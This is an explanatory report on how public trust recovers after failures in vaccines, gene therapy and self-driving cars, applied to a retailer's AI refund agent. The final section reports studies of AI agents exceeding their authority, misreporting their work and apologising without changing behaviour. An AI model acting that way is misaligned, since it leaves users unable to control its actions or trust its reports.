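In their 2021 working paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared the two kinds of district, which had followed similar trends before July 2011. This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccine recorded on the child's vaccination card. Health workers held as many polio vaccination drives as before in the strongly Islamist districts, so parents were probably refusing the vaccine rather than struggling to get it. Vaccination fell further for girls, as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation story. The distrust also spread well beyond vaccines, as parents in these districts became less likely to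 take a sick child to a qualified doctor.

The loss of trust seems to have been fairly short. Children born in the year after the exposure had persistently lower vaccination rates, but the effect was weaker for those born after mid-2012. From about that time, vaccinators carried religious rulings in favour of vaccination and worked with local clerics. The clerics may have brought parents back, although the study does not test this. Even this short loss of trust led to more polio cases where Islamist support was high.

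As far as anyone knows, the vaccines in the sham campaign were safe. Parents had learned that people offering vaccines might be lying about their reasons, and a better vaccine could not fix that. For the retailer, the closest parallel would be customers discovering that the refund agent had secretly been collecting information about them. A burst of wrong refunds is a different kind of failure, and the Pakistani figures are weak evidence of how customers would react to it.

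### HPV vaccination in Japan

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer, and the vaccine against it works best before a girl is exposed to the virus. Japan began funding the vaccine in 2010. In March 2013 a leading newspaper reported that a teenager had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her injections, and other families soon told similar stories. Japan added the vaccine to its routine programme that April. On 14 June the health ministry stopped actively recommending it, though girls could still get it free.

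The Japanese health ministry's committee wanted to keep the recommendation of the HPV vaccine suspended until it knew how often girls suffered lasting pain that the vaccine might have caused (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *Status of HPV Vaccination*, 2025, in Japanese). It set no date or threshold for ending the suspension, which lasted almost nine years, until April 2022. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government's own reviewers repeatedly found no link between the vaccine and the symptoms during that time. Each time a victims' group rejected the finding, newspapers took up its case, and the ministry left the suspension in place.

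HPV vaccination in Japan collapsed almost completely, even though girls were still offered the same free vaccine. *Cumulative HPV Vaccination Rates to the End of Fiscal 2025* (Yagi, 2026, in Japanese) gives the share of girls who had a first dose by the year they turned 16. It was about 78% for girls born in 1998, 68% for 1999, 14% for 2000 and under 1% for 2002, counting birth years from April to March.

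Some of the low uptake came from a lack of information rather than distrust. When a government stops recommending a vaccine, many families never hear that their daughter is eligible. In October 2020 the ministry asked local authorities to send families information about the vaccine, still without recommending it. Among girls in their last year of eligibility, the share who had a first dose rose from 1.2% in fiscal 2019 to 9.2% in fiscal 2020.

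In 2022 Japan also offered free catch-up doses to women who had missed out. Of those born in 2001, about 8% had a first dose in the first year of the offer and another 8% in the second. In the third year, when the offer was due to expire, 25% did. Many of these women had probably put off the decision rather than decided against the vaccine, since a deadline does not make a vaccine look safer. A well-timed invitation might likewise win back the retailer's customers who have stopped looking at the evidence.

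By March 2026, 43% of women born in 2001 had received at least one dose of HPV vaccine. Among girls born in 2009, who had just reached the end of their eligibility, the national figure was 55%, according to the City of Sapporo's *Cumulative First-Dose HPV Vaccination by Age* (in Japanese). This was about 30% lower than the 78% that girls born in 1998 had reached at the same age. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2024, which Ellingson and colleagues use, is lower, at 39%.

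These records suggest a φ of roughly 0.4. Average coverage across the birth years 2000 to 2009 is now about 50%, compared with 88% for women born in 1998, who could also use the catch-up offer. Coverage is therefore about 43% lower than Japan might have expected. The true φ is probably higher, since a dose at 23 prevents less cancer than a dose at 13. The estimate also mixes the public's distrust with the government's inaction. In modelling studies, this loss of coverage eventually leads to about 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

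### The same vaccine in other countries

Other countries had similar scares about the same vaccine. In every case that Ellingson and colleagues studied, investigators found that the vaccine had not caused the reported harm. Vaccination coverage recovered much more in some countries than in others.

| Country | Before the scare | Lowest year | 2024 | Shortfall in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% | 6% |
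| Ireland | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% | At least 14% |
| Colombia | 98% | 6% (2016) | 60% | 39% |

The last column is the difference between the first and third figures, divided by the first. It understates φ, which would also include the girls who went unvaccinated in the years between.

Denmark never withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine. From 2017 to 2019 its health authorities, doctors' association and cancer society ran a joint campaign based largely on the stories of women who had had cervical cancer. Ireland ran a similar campaign and also began sending parents a leaflet months before the injections to give them time to read about the vaccine. Coverage rose in both countries during the campaigns. The campaigns may not have caused the rise, since alarm can fade by itself, and the case studies rely on experts who were often involved in the programmes.

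In 2014, girls in the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Acre reported fainting, headaches and leg problems after HPV vaccination. Neurologists and psychiatrists in São Paulo investigated promptly and found no link to the vaccine, and coverage there held up. In Acre, parents had only rumours to go on until the health ministry commissioned an investigation in 2019. It also found no link, but many mothers rejected the finding, and coverage in Acre fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023. São Paulo is richer and has better hospitals, so the speed of the investigation may not explain the whole difference.

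Keeping a pilot small may not contain the damage to trust. India tried the HPV vaccine in demonstration projects in two states in 2009 and 2010. Four girls in the projects died, and the government suspended the work in April 2010. A committee later attributed the deaths to poisoning, drowning and fever. India did not start a national programme until February 2026, almost 16 years after the suspension, though price and competing priorities probably account for some of the delay. Mongolia stopped a pilot of about 9,000 girls in 2012 after rumours about infertility, and waited until 2024 to try again. News of one mishandled refund could likewise reach far more people than the customers in the retailer's 200-refund pilot.

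### Two technologies that recovered

Trust recovered fastest after one of the worst failures, a polio vaccine that gave children polio in 1955. The US government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine on 12 April, the same day researchers announced that a huge trial had succeeded. Within two weeks doctors were reporting polio in children who had just been vaccinated. Most of the cases came from vaccine made by one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories of California. Salk's process used formaldehyde to kill the virus, but some of Cutter's batches still contained live virus. It killed ten people and paralysed well over 100, including relatives and neighbours who caught it from the children.

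Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April. In early May the Surgeon General halted the national programme while inspectors examined each manufacturer in turn, and he began to release vaccine again later that month. New rules required more sensitive safety tests and better filtering to remove clumps that could shield live virus from the formaldehyde. Canada, whose vaccine came from another laboratory, kept its programme going.

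Americans returned to the polio vaccine. Polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1956 and 5,500 in 1957. Case counts are an indirect measure of trust because polio rose and fell naturally from year to year, but a drop that large would be hard to explain if most parents had refused the vaccine. Officials had been able to tell parents which company's vaccine was dangerous, and Cutter never sold polio vaccine again. φ was 1 for Cutter's vaccine but close to 0 for the polio vaccine as a whole.

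Gene therapy took much longer to recover. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disorder with drugs and diet, with a corrected gene carried into his liver by a modified cold virus. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious breaches of the trial's rules, including a failure to report earlier side effects properly, and in January 2000 it stopped human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. A few years later, several children in a French gene therapy trial developed leukaemia, and the FDA paused similar American trials.

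Research continued elsewhere, but European regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2012. The FDA approved its first in August 2017, for leukaemia, and another that December, for an inherited form of blindness. The eighteen years between Gelsinger's death and the first FDA approval are a poor measure of distrust, because the technology of 1999 was not ready for general use. Many researchers spent those years switching to a different carrier, adeno-associated virus, which usually provokes a milder immune response. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, ran the laboratory that found the version now used to treat spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of infants. Nobody knows how much sooner these treatments would have arrived if Gelsinger had lived. Some of the delay was probably worthwhile, because resuming trials quickly with the old virus might have killed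 more patients.

### What separated lasting losses from short ones

With so few cases, no single factor can explain the outcomes, but comparing them does rule out some simple explanations.

| Case | How long the loss lasted | What people could use instead | Organised opponents | Official suspension | Fault found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after Chernobyl | Decades for new plants | Coal and gas | Fossil-fuel companies, miners' unions, environmental groups | In some countries | Yes, in the Soviet design |
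| Childhood vaccines in Pakistan | Weaker after about a year | Nothing equivalent | The Taliban | No | No faulty vaccine |
| HPV vaccine in Japan | Over 12 years, incomplete | Cancer screening | A victims' group | Almost nine years | No fault found |
| HPV vaccine in Denmark | About a decade, nearly complete | Cancer screening | Less organised | No | No fault found |
| Polio vaccine in the US | Months to about two years | Nothing equivalent | Few | Weeks | Yes |
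| Gene therapy | 13 to 18 years to first Western approvals | Often nothing | Few | Of particular trials | Largely, with new carriers |

Public trust can recover after an official suspension. The US government stopped polio vaccination altogether, a harsher step than Japan took with the HPV vaccine, and the public returned. But US officials had a task they could finish. They inspected each manufacturer, changed the production process and released the vaccine that passed. Japanese officials were waiting for enough reassurance about symptoms that the vaccine had not caused, and no finding settled the matter.

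This suggests that a false alarm can be harder to recover from than a real defect. A company that finds a defect can show people what it changed, but one with nothing to fix can only keep insisting that the product was safe. The retailer can publish the cause and the correction if its agent paid the wrong customers, but it has no repair to announce if it faces a false rumour that agents quietly mark down customers who complain.

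A repair helps restore trust only if people think it applies to the product they are being offered. Engineers studied and upgraded every reactor of the Chernobyl type, and Western reactors already had a different design, but Western reactors faced a public backlash too. Many people evidently distrusted nuclear power in general, much as a customer may judge all AI agents by the one that failed. Nuclear companies tried to reassure the public through joint safety bodies, but Cutter's competitors had an easier task because the fault lay with one named firm.

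People also accepted a technology again sooner when they were afraid to go without it. American parents in 1955 expected polio every summer, and many gene therapy patients were already dying. By contrast, a girl who skips the HPV vaccine notices nothing for decades, and a country that gives up nuclear power still has electricity. The retailer's customers also have little to fear from refusing its agent, because they can always ask for an employee.

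Organised opponents have a less consistent effect. The Taliban were far more dangerous than Japan's victims' group, and their supporters went on to attack vaccinators, yet the fall in vaccination seems to have eased sooner in Pakistan than in Japan. Opponents probably do the most damage when officials hesitate, as in Japan, or when brief public fear lets opponents secure laws and construction delays that outlast it, as the fossil-fuel industry tried to do in Washington.

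### The failures that nobody remembers

All of these cases are famous, and that makes them a poor sample. Suppose that of 100 public failures, 10 cause a lasting loss of trust and 90 are forgotten within a year. If historians study all 10 of the lasting losses but only 10 of the others, half the cases in the record will be lasting, although the true share is one in ten. (The numbers are invented.)

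Ellingson and colleagues studied seven countries where a safety scare had disrupted HPV vaccination. They left out Britain, which also had a scare, because coverage never fell there. That makes sense for a study of how programmes recover, but it means the sample cannot be used to estimate how often a scare disrupts vaccination. Similarly, few people outside Japan have heard of the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer than Fukushima to the centre of the 2011 earthquake and faced waves of similar height. Poberejsky and Gex recount that it shut down safely and local people took refuge there.

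Selection can also make recovery look more common than it is. If an early accident ends a technology, there may be no industry or users left, and nobody who wants to measure the loss. Polio vaccine and gene therapy are well-known recoveries partly because they later succeeded. A study that starts in the year of lowest vaccination coverage will usually find some improvement afterwards, regardless of what anyone did to restore trust.

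The cases are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The retailer has good reason to test its plans against φ values of 0.05 and 0.5, but not to treat their average as a forecast. A better estimate would need a list of every failure, compiled before anyone knew which ones the public would remember. American regulators collect something close to this for self-driving cars.

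## What self-driving cars show about early accidents and staged permits

Since 2021, companies that run automated cars on American roads have had to report their crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, including crashes the press did not cover. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used the reports up to 2024. It counted 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that a human driver would probably have called the police about 159 of them. Only one, a Cruise robotaxi's collision in October 2023, set off a crisis that closed a company. Pony.ai lost its Californian permit for driverless tests in 2021 after one of its cars hit a road divider, but few people remember this. The list leaves out failures that were not crashes, such as a car blocking a fire engine, and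 it starts after the first death involving an automated car. Even so, it suggests that very few failures do lasting damage.

Self-driving cars are the closest example we have to a completed test of how fast to release an autonomous technology. They act for hours without a person's approval, regulators have allowed them onto roads in stages, and some of the companies that built them have already given up. They differ from the retailer's refund agent because pedestrians never chose to deal with them and nobody can reverse a death. People will therefore probably forgive a car's mistake less readily than a wrong refund.

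### California's three permits

California permits self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. It must then test them with nobody at the wheel before it can apply for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. A company that carries passengers also needs permits from the state's utilities commission.

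In April 2026, California adopted rules that require an ordinary car to complete 50,000 miles in each of two testing phases and a heavy truck to complete 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. At least 26 other states allow testing under less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

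The 50,000-mile requirement is a weak test of safety. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a driver with twice that crash rate still has a 69% chance. Statistical tests for rare failures need far more driving than this, so the permit decision has to depend mostly on the safety case.

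The rules for scaling back a deployment look more useful. The DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. It also collects data on system failures, stranded cars and hard braking, so it can spot problems before anyone is hurt. It can still revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", though Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define the term. The retailer could do something similar by cutting its agent's refund limit from $500 to $50 after a bad week, so that the agent can still issue small refunds.

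### Uber's death in Tempe

Uber's fatal accident happened in the most cautious stage, with an employee at the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when the software was in control. The safety driver was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two employees to one.

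The accident shows how little protection a supervisor offers after hours in which nothing goes wrong, as with the employee who approves refunds without reading them. It doesn't show whether California's permits work, because it happened in Arizona, which required no such permit. Uber had begun driving in San Francisco without a permit in December 2016, and it sent its cars to Arizona after California's DMV revoked their registrations.

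Uber stopped its tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended them in the state eight days after the death. The company resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, two years later. By then the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's taxi business and the unit was losing a lot of money, so the death was probably only part of the reason. The persistence of trust loss, φ, was close to 1 for Uber's own self-driving car but much lower for self-driving cars in general. Uber's app now offers rides in Waymo's cars.

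### What Cruise left out

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had gone through all of California's permit stages. It opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and had added Austin, Phoenix and Houston by October 2023. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and Cruise did.

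On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met officials the next day and did not tell them about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that the employees had tried to play the full video, but a bad internet connection interrupted it and nobody then described what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the employees had set out to deceive anyone. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In November 2024 it admitted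 filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The next month General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on robotaxis, stopped funding them, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

The collision was partly bad luck, since another driver had started it. The crash reports don't show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. IIHS attributed 50 of the 159 more serious crashes to Cruise and 89 to Waymo, but it could not calculate a rate for Cruise without mileage data. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

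### Waymo's seventeen years

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took until 2020 to offer driverless rides to the public, in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It did not carry public riders on freeways until November 2025. A year later it operated in about 15 American cities, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

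Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They had 95% fewer crashes per mile that caused serious injury or death. The human rate for injury crashes includes the roughly one in three that people never report, an adjustment based on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

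IIHS, which does not sell cars, got a similar result from about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers. The two sources differ more on individual cities. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes is 90%, in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The gap may be due to the different crash types and years they measured, but a regulator in San Francisco should probably not rely on the 90% figure.

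In November 2026 Waymo's cars failed on freeways, which none of these comparisons covers. Three cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on them, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo had already tried to fix the construction-zone problem, but its cars kept entering the zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

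Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered them, including Phoenix and Miami, where California's order did not apply. It was the second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

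The human figures in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways. Hundreds of millions of miles of safe driving on city streets therefore gave very little evidence of how the cars would handle a row of cones at 65 miles an hour. A crash count would also have missed this failure, because there was no crash. Similarly, a refund agent that has handled 20,000 small refunds well has given the retailer little evidence of how it will handle account changes.

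### What the public said and what riders did

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, has repeatedly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives the earliest result below. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* gives the results on either side of the Tempe accident. The later results come from Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) and CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025).

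| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About 75% | 19% | No pedestrian deaths yet |
| Late 2017 | 63% | | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | | The Tempe death and a fatal Tesla crash, weeks before |
| 2022 | 55% | | |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | Cruise's collision still months away |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | Cruise's collision, three months before |
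| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | Cruise's closure, a month before |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points after the Tempe death, but only to about where it had been a year earlier, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The largest jump, of 13 points, came before the Cruise collision, and fear was slightly lower in the first survey after that collision. Accidents evidently affect survey answers for a while, but so do other things, and an annual poll can miss an effect that fades within months.

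These surveys cover self-driving cars in general, and many respondents probably think of Tesla's Autopilot, which needs a human driver to watch it. A survey about robotaxis is more relevant. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over those years, while comfort with automated trains increased. People's preferences shifted towards systems that assist a driver, and their most common worry was malfunction.

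Waymo grew quickly during the same period. It gave about 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and now gives five times as many. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo got worse in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

The two trends are compatible because Waymo can grow without the trust of the average American. If 13% of American drivers would trust such a car, that is roughly 30 million people, far more than Waymo could carry. In a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service and most doubted that the cars were safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Waymo's business there grew anyway, and its few willing riders kept producing evidence about the cars for everyone else, as the optimists do in the models of social learning.

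Rising ridership is weak evidence that trust has recovered, though. Waymo kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so the number of cars limited the number of rides. Even if the Cruise collision had put off a third of the people on that list, Waymo's rides would still have increased as it added cars.

This also makes it hard to tell whether Cruise's collision reduced demand for Waymo. Ride totals and national polls are not enough to settle the question, which would require weekly data on booking requests from people who could choose either service. Regulators did treat the two companies separately. In March 2024, five months after the collision, the utilities commission let Waymo expand into Los Angeles and down the San Francisco Peninsula, over the objections of local officials.

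### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known argument for deploying self-driving cars quickly comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how many people would die if regulators held the cars back until they were nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

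RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles that Americans drive. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers are more eager and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

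Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures. In their main report, *The Enemy of Good*, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run. The totals were comparable at best, and only if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible because the cars learn by driving. The permissive policy also saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

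The model cannot represent a crash that puts buyers off. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user enters how quickly people will adopt the cars, and the model calculates the deaths. RAND's scenarios partly allow for distrust by assuming that people adopt safer cars sooner, but none includes a scandal over the early cars that makes sales collapse. Yet Kalra told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and perhaps cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right time to launch was probably somewhere between the two extremes.

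On RAND's figures, launching self-driving cars in 2020 saves more lives than waiting until 2040 unless a backlash is severe enough to destroy more than 47% of the benefit (φ = 1 − 580,000/1,100,000 ≈ 0.47). If a backlash is only 50% likely, it would have to destroy about 95% of the benefit (φ ≈ 0.95) for waiting to save more lives on average.

In a crude model where human drivers would otherwise kill 52,000 people every year and adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's dates, the early launch saves 1.09 million lives and the late one saves 560,000, close to RAND's totals. If a crash just after the 2020 launch made everyone refuse the cars for some years, and adoption then restarted from zero at its old pace, the early launch would still save more lives as long as the refusal lasted less than about 14 years. Uber's and Cruise's accidents caused no comparable refusal across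 the industry. The refusal of new reactors after Chernobyl lasted longer than 14 years, whatever its causes.

All of this compares an early launch with twenty years of waiting, and few people propose waiting that long. In the same crude version, a delay of five years costs about 190,000 lives, or 17% of the benefit, even if the cars are no safer when they finally go on sale. Suppose the early launch carries a 40% chance of a backlash with a φ of 0.5, for an expected loss of 20%. A five-year delay that removed the danger would then be slightly better than launching at once. A delay that only halved the danger would be worse. (The 40% is invented, and the answer turns on it.)

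Waymo's record also weakens one of RAND's premises. In their first 50 million driverless miles, its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even 271 million miles is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. So very large safety gains were possible without widespread deployment, at least for a taxi service that chooses its own streets. The gains were not quick, however, and Waymo still needed to drive on public roads to achieve them.

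### What three companies can show about staging

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at the time of failure | Tests with a safety driver | Deployment in several cities | Deployment, recently extended to freeways |
| Harm | One death | One serious injury | None reported |
| Official response | Arizona suspended its tests | California suspended its driverless permits | California barred it from freeways |
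| Disclosure | Stopped its own tests at once | Did not tell officials about the dragging | Publishes its driverless mileage |
| Money | Heavy losses, then the pandemic | Over $10 billion from General Motors | Backing from Google's parent company |
| Result | Gave up the unit in 2020 | Closed in 2024 | Still operating in cities |

Cruise and Waymo went through the same Californian permits, so the permits cannot explain why Cruise closed and Waymo survived. Cruise did expand faster once it had them, from one city to four in under two years. But it also had different software and different managers, and its owner had an ordinary car business to protect. With three companies and at least four differences between them, no comparison can isolate the effect of pace or show that Waymo survived because it was gradual.

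Waymo has also been luckier than Cruise. No Waymo car has yet had a pedestrian thrown under its front wheels by another driver, as a Cruise car did. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child at low speed near a school in Santa Monica, causing only minor injuries. Waymo says it contacted NHTSA the same day. The service continued, but it might have continued even if Waymo had waited a week to report the crash.

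The case for candour is a little stronger than the case for pace, because the DMV suspended Cruise partly for misrepresentation. If Cruise had described the dragging when it met officials, it might still have been suspended, but it would not have faced a criminal case. The retailer can easily apply this lesson by deciding before the launch who will report a bad weekend of refunds, and to whom.

Staging helped in November 2026. Because Waymo had treated freeways as a separate step, the DMV could restrict its freeway driving and leave its city service running. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers driverless tests as well as paid rides, so Waymo will apparently have to put people back at the wheel on freeways to show that it has solved the problem. It can still gather evidence and earn fares on city streets. Cruise lost its permits for every street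 in California at once and had no smaller service there to rebuild from.

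## What failures have done to trust in AI agents so far

Nobody publishes a full list of software agents' failures like the one American regulators publish for automated-car crashes. The retailer has to judge how those failures have affected trust from experiments in which people watch an AI system make a mistake, surveys of companies and customers, and a few figures on their behavior. These sources can conflict, as when Waymo's rides multiplied while Americans' impression of it got worse.

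### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

The best-known experiments came before language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, while others watched a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The customer in the bandit model gives up on an agent because she lacks evidence, but some of these participants rejected the better forecaster after seeing it do better.

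Later studies found a less consistent pattern. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, people's reactions to an algorithm's mistake may depend on the task, their own expertise and whether they can check the output. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports that Dietvorst and his colleagues later reduced the aversion by giving people a little control over the algorithm. The retailer could try this by letting a customer choose between a refund and a replacement before its agent acts.

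In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) measured how a single mistake affected people's trust in an AI financial adviser. In their first experiment, with 189 participants, people initially preferred an algorithmic adviser to a human one. In the second, 294 participants received three rounds of simulated advice. One wrong recommendation lowered trust and accounted for about 14% of the variation in it (η² = 0.141), which psychologists usually call a large effect. Participants who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error.

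People may also react more strongly to an AI system's mistake than to a person's. A vendor's summary of another experiment, OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, reports the weight people gave to advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. The weight fell by 0.45 after an AI adviser's error and by 0.34 after a human's. For example, a shopper who thinks a used camera is worth $100 might normally settle on $170 when her adviser says $200, a weight of 0.7. After an error, she would settle on $125 with an AI adviser and $136 with a human one.

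These experiments measure a first reaction, so they cannot show whether someone who distrusts an adviser in the next round would still distrust it a year later.

### Apologies and explanations

*Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the retailer's situation. In it, 357 people used a simulated customer-service agent for an online shop. The agent either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand the customer at all. It then apologised, explained its answer, showed what would have led to a different answer, or asked questions. Every response except asking questions raised trust compared with doing nothing, and apologies worked about as well as explanations.

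In an experiment with 261 participants, Konopka and Wiesche measured both people's stated trust in the agent and whether they kept using it. Apologies and explanations restored stated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the agent after an explanation. A retailer that only surveyed its customers about trust would miss this difference.

Other studies support admitting the mistake. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Klein, Wurm and colleagues had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. People trusted the assistant more if it told them about its errors, and telling them early tended to work better. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error, though they disagreed about what a chatbot should say after inventing a fact.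 That study measured which apologies people liked, which is weaker evidence than whether they used the chatbot again.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should blame itself for an error. OwnYourAI's summary reports that apologies worked better when the AI system attributed the error to outside causes. But Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, found the opposite among 512 participants in China, who read a conversation in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. In their experiment, the doctor that didn't blame itself blamed the patient for giving too little information. That may explain the difference, since people probably forgive an excuse more easily when it doesn't blame them. The retailer's agent should not tell a customer that she phrased her complaint badly.

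Explaining an error may also lead some people to trust an adviser too much. Han and Ko found some evidence that trust was higher after an explained error than before it, even though the explanation had not made the adviser's next recommendation any more accurate.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments with robots in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated. Trust also fell more sharply when the robot broke a promise. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes research in which none of these responses fully restored trust. Han and Ko's more hopeful result came after a single error. The retailer can probably recover from one bad weekend by explaining what happened, but if it announces that it has fixed the agent and the errors return, it may be worse off than if it had said nothing.

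An agent's apology also doesn't guarantee what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out that an agent could say it is apologising to repair trust and then refuse to cooperate on the next move.

### Living through a failure and reading about one

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for *Babysitting AI Agents* and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not wanted. One user reported that a coding agent stuck in a loop had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

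The researchers then showed short accounts of such failures to 73 people who often used agents. Each participant rated five kinds of failure. In 187 of the 365 ratings, the participant had experienced that kind of failure, and in 114 they had not but thought it plausible. On a scale of 1 to 5, people who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who only thought it plausible. They also rated it 0.6 points less serious.

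This matters for public failures because most people only read about them. If the retailer's agent refunds the wrong customers for a weekend, the thousands who read about it may be more reluctant to use the agent afterwards than the hundreds whose accounts the retailer corrected.

The sample probably exaggerates the difference. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, nearly half of them software engineers, so they missed anyone who had given up on agents after a failure. Participants also described reactions they remembered or imagined. Still, their accounts show what experienced users do instead of quitting. Clearer instructions made up 36% of the longer-term changes they proposed. They tended to restrict an agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and to check more by hand when it had misreported its work. One participant who had discarded all of an agent's changes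 and redone the job manually was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

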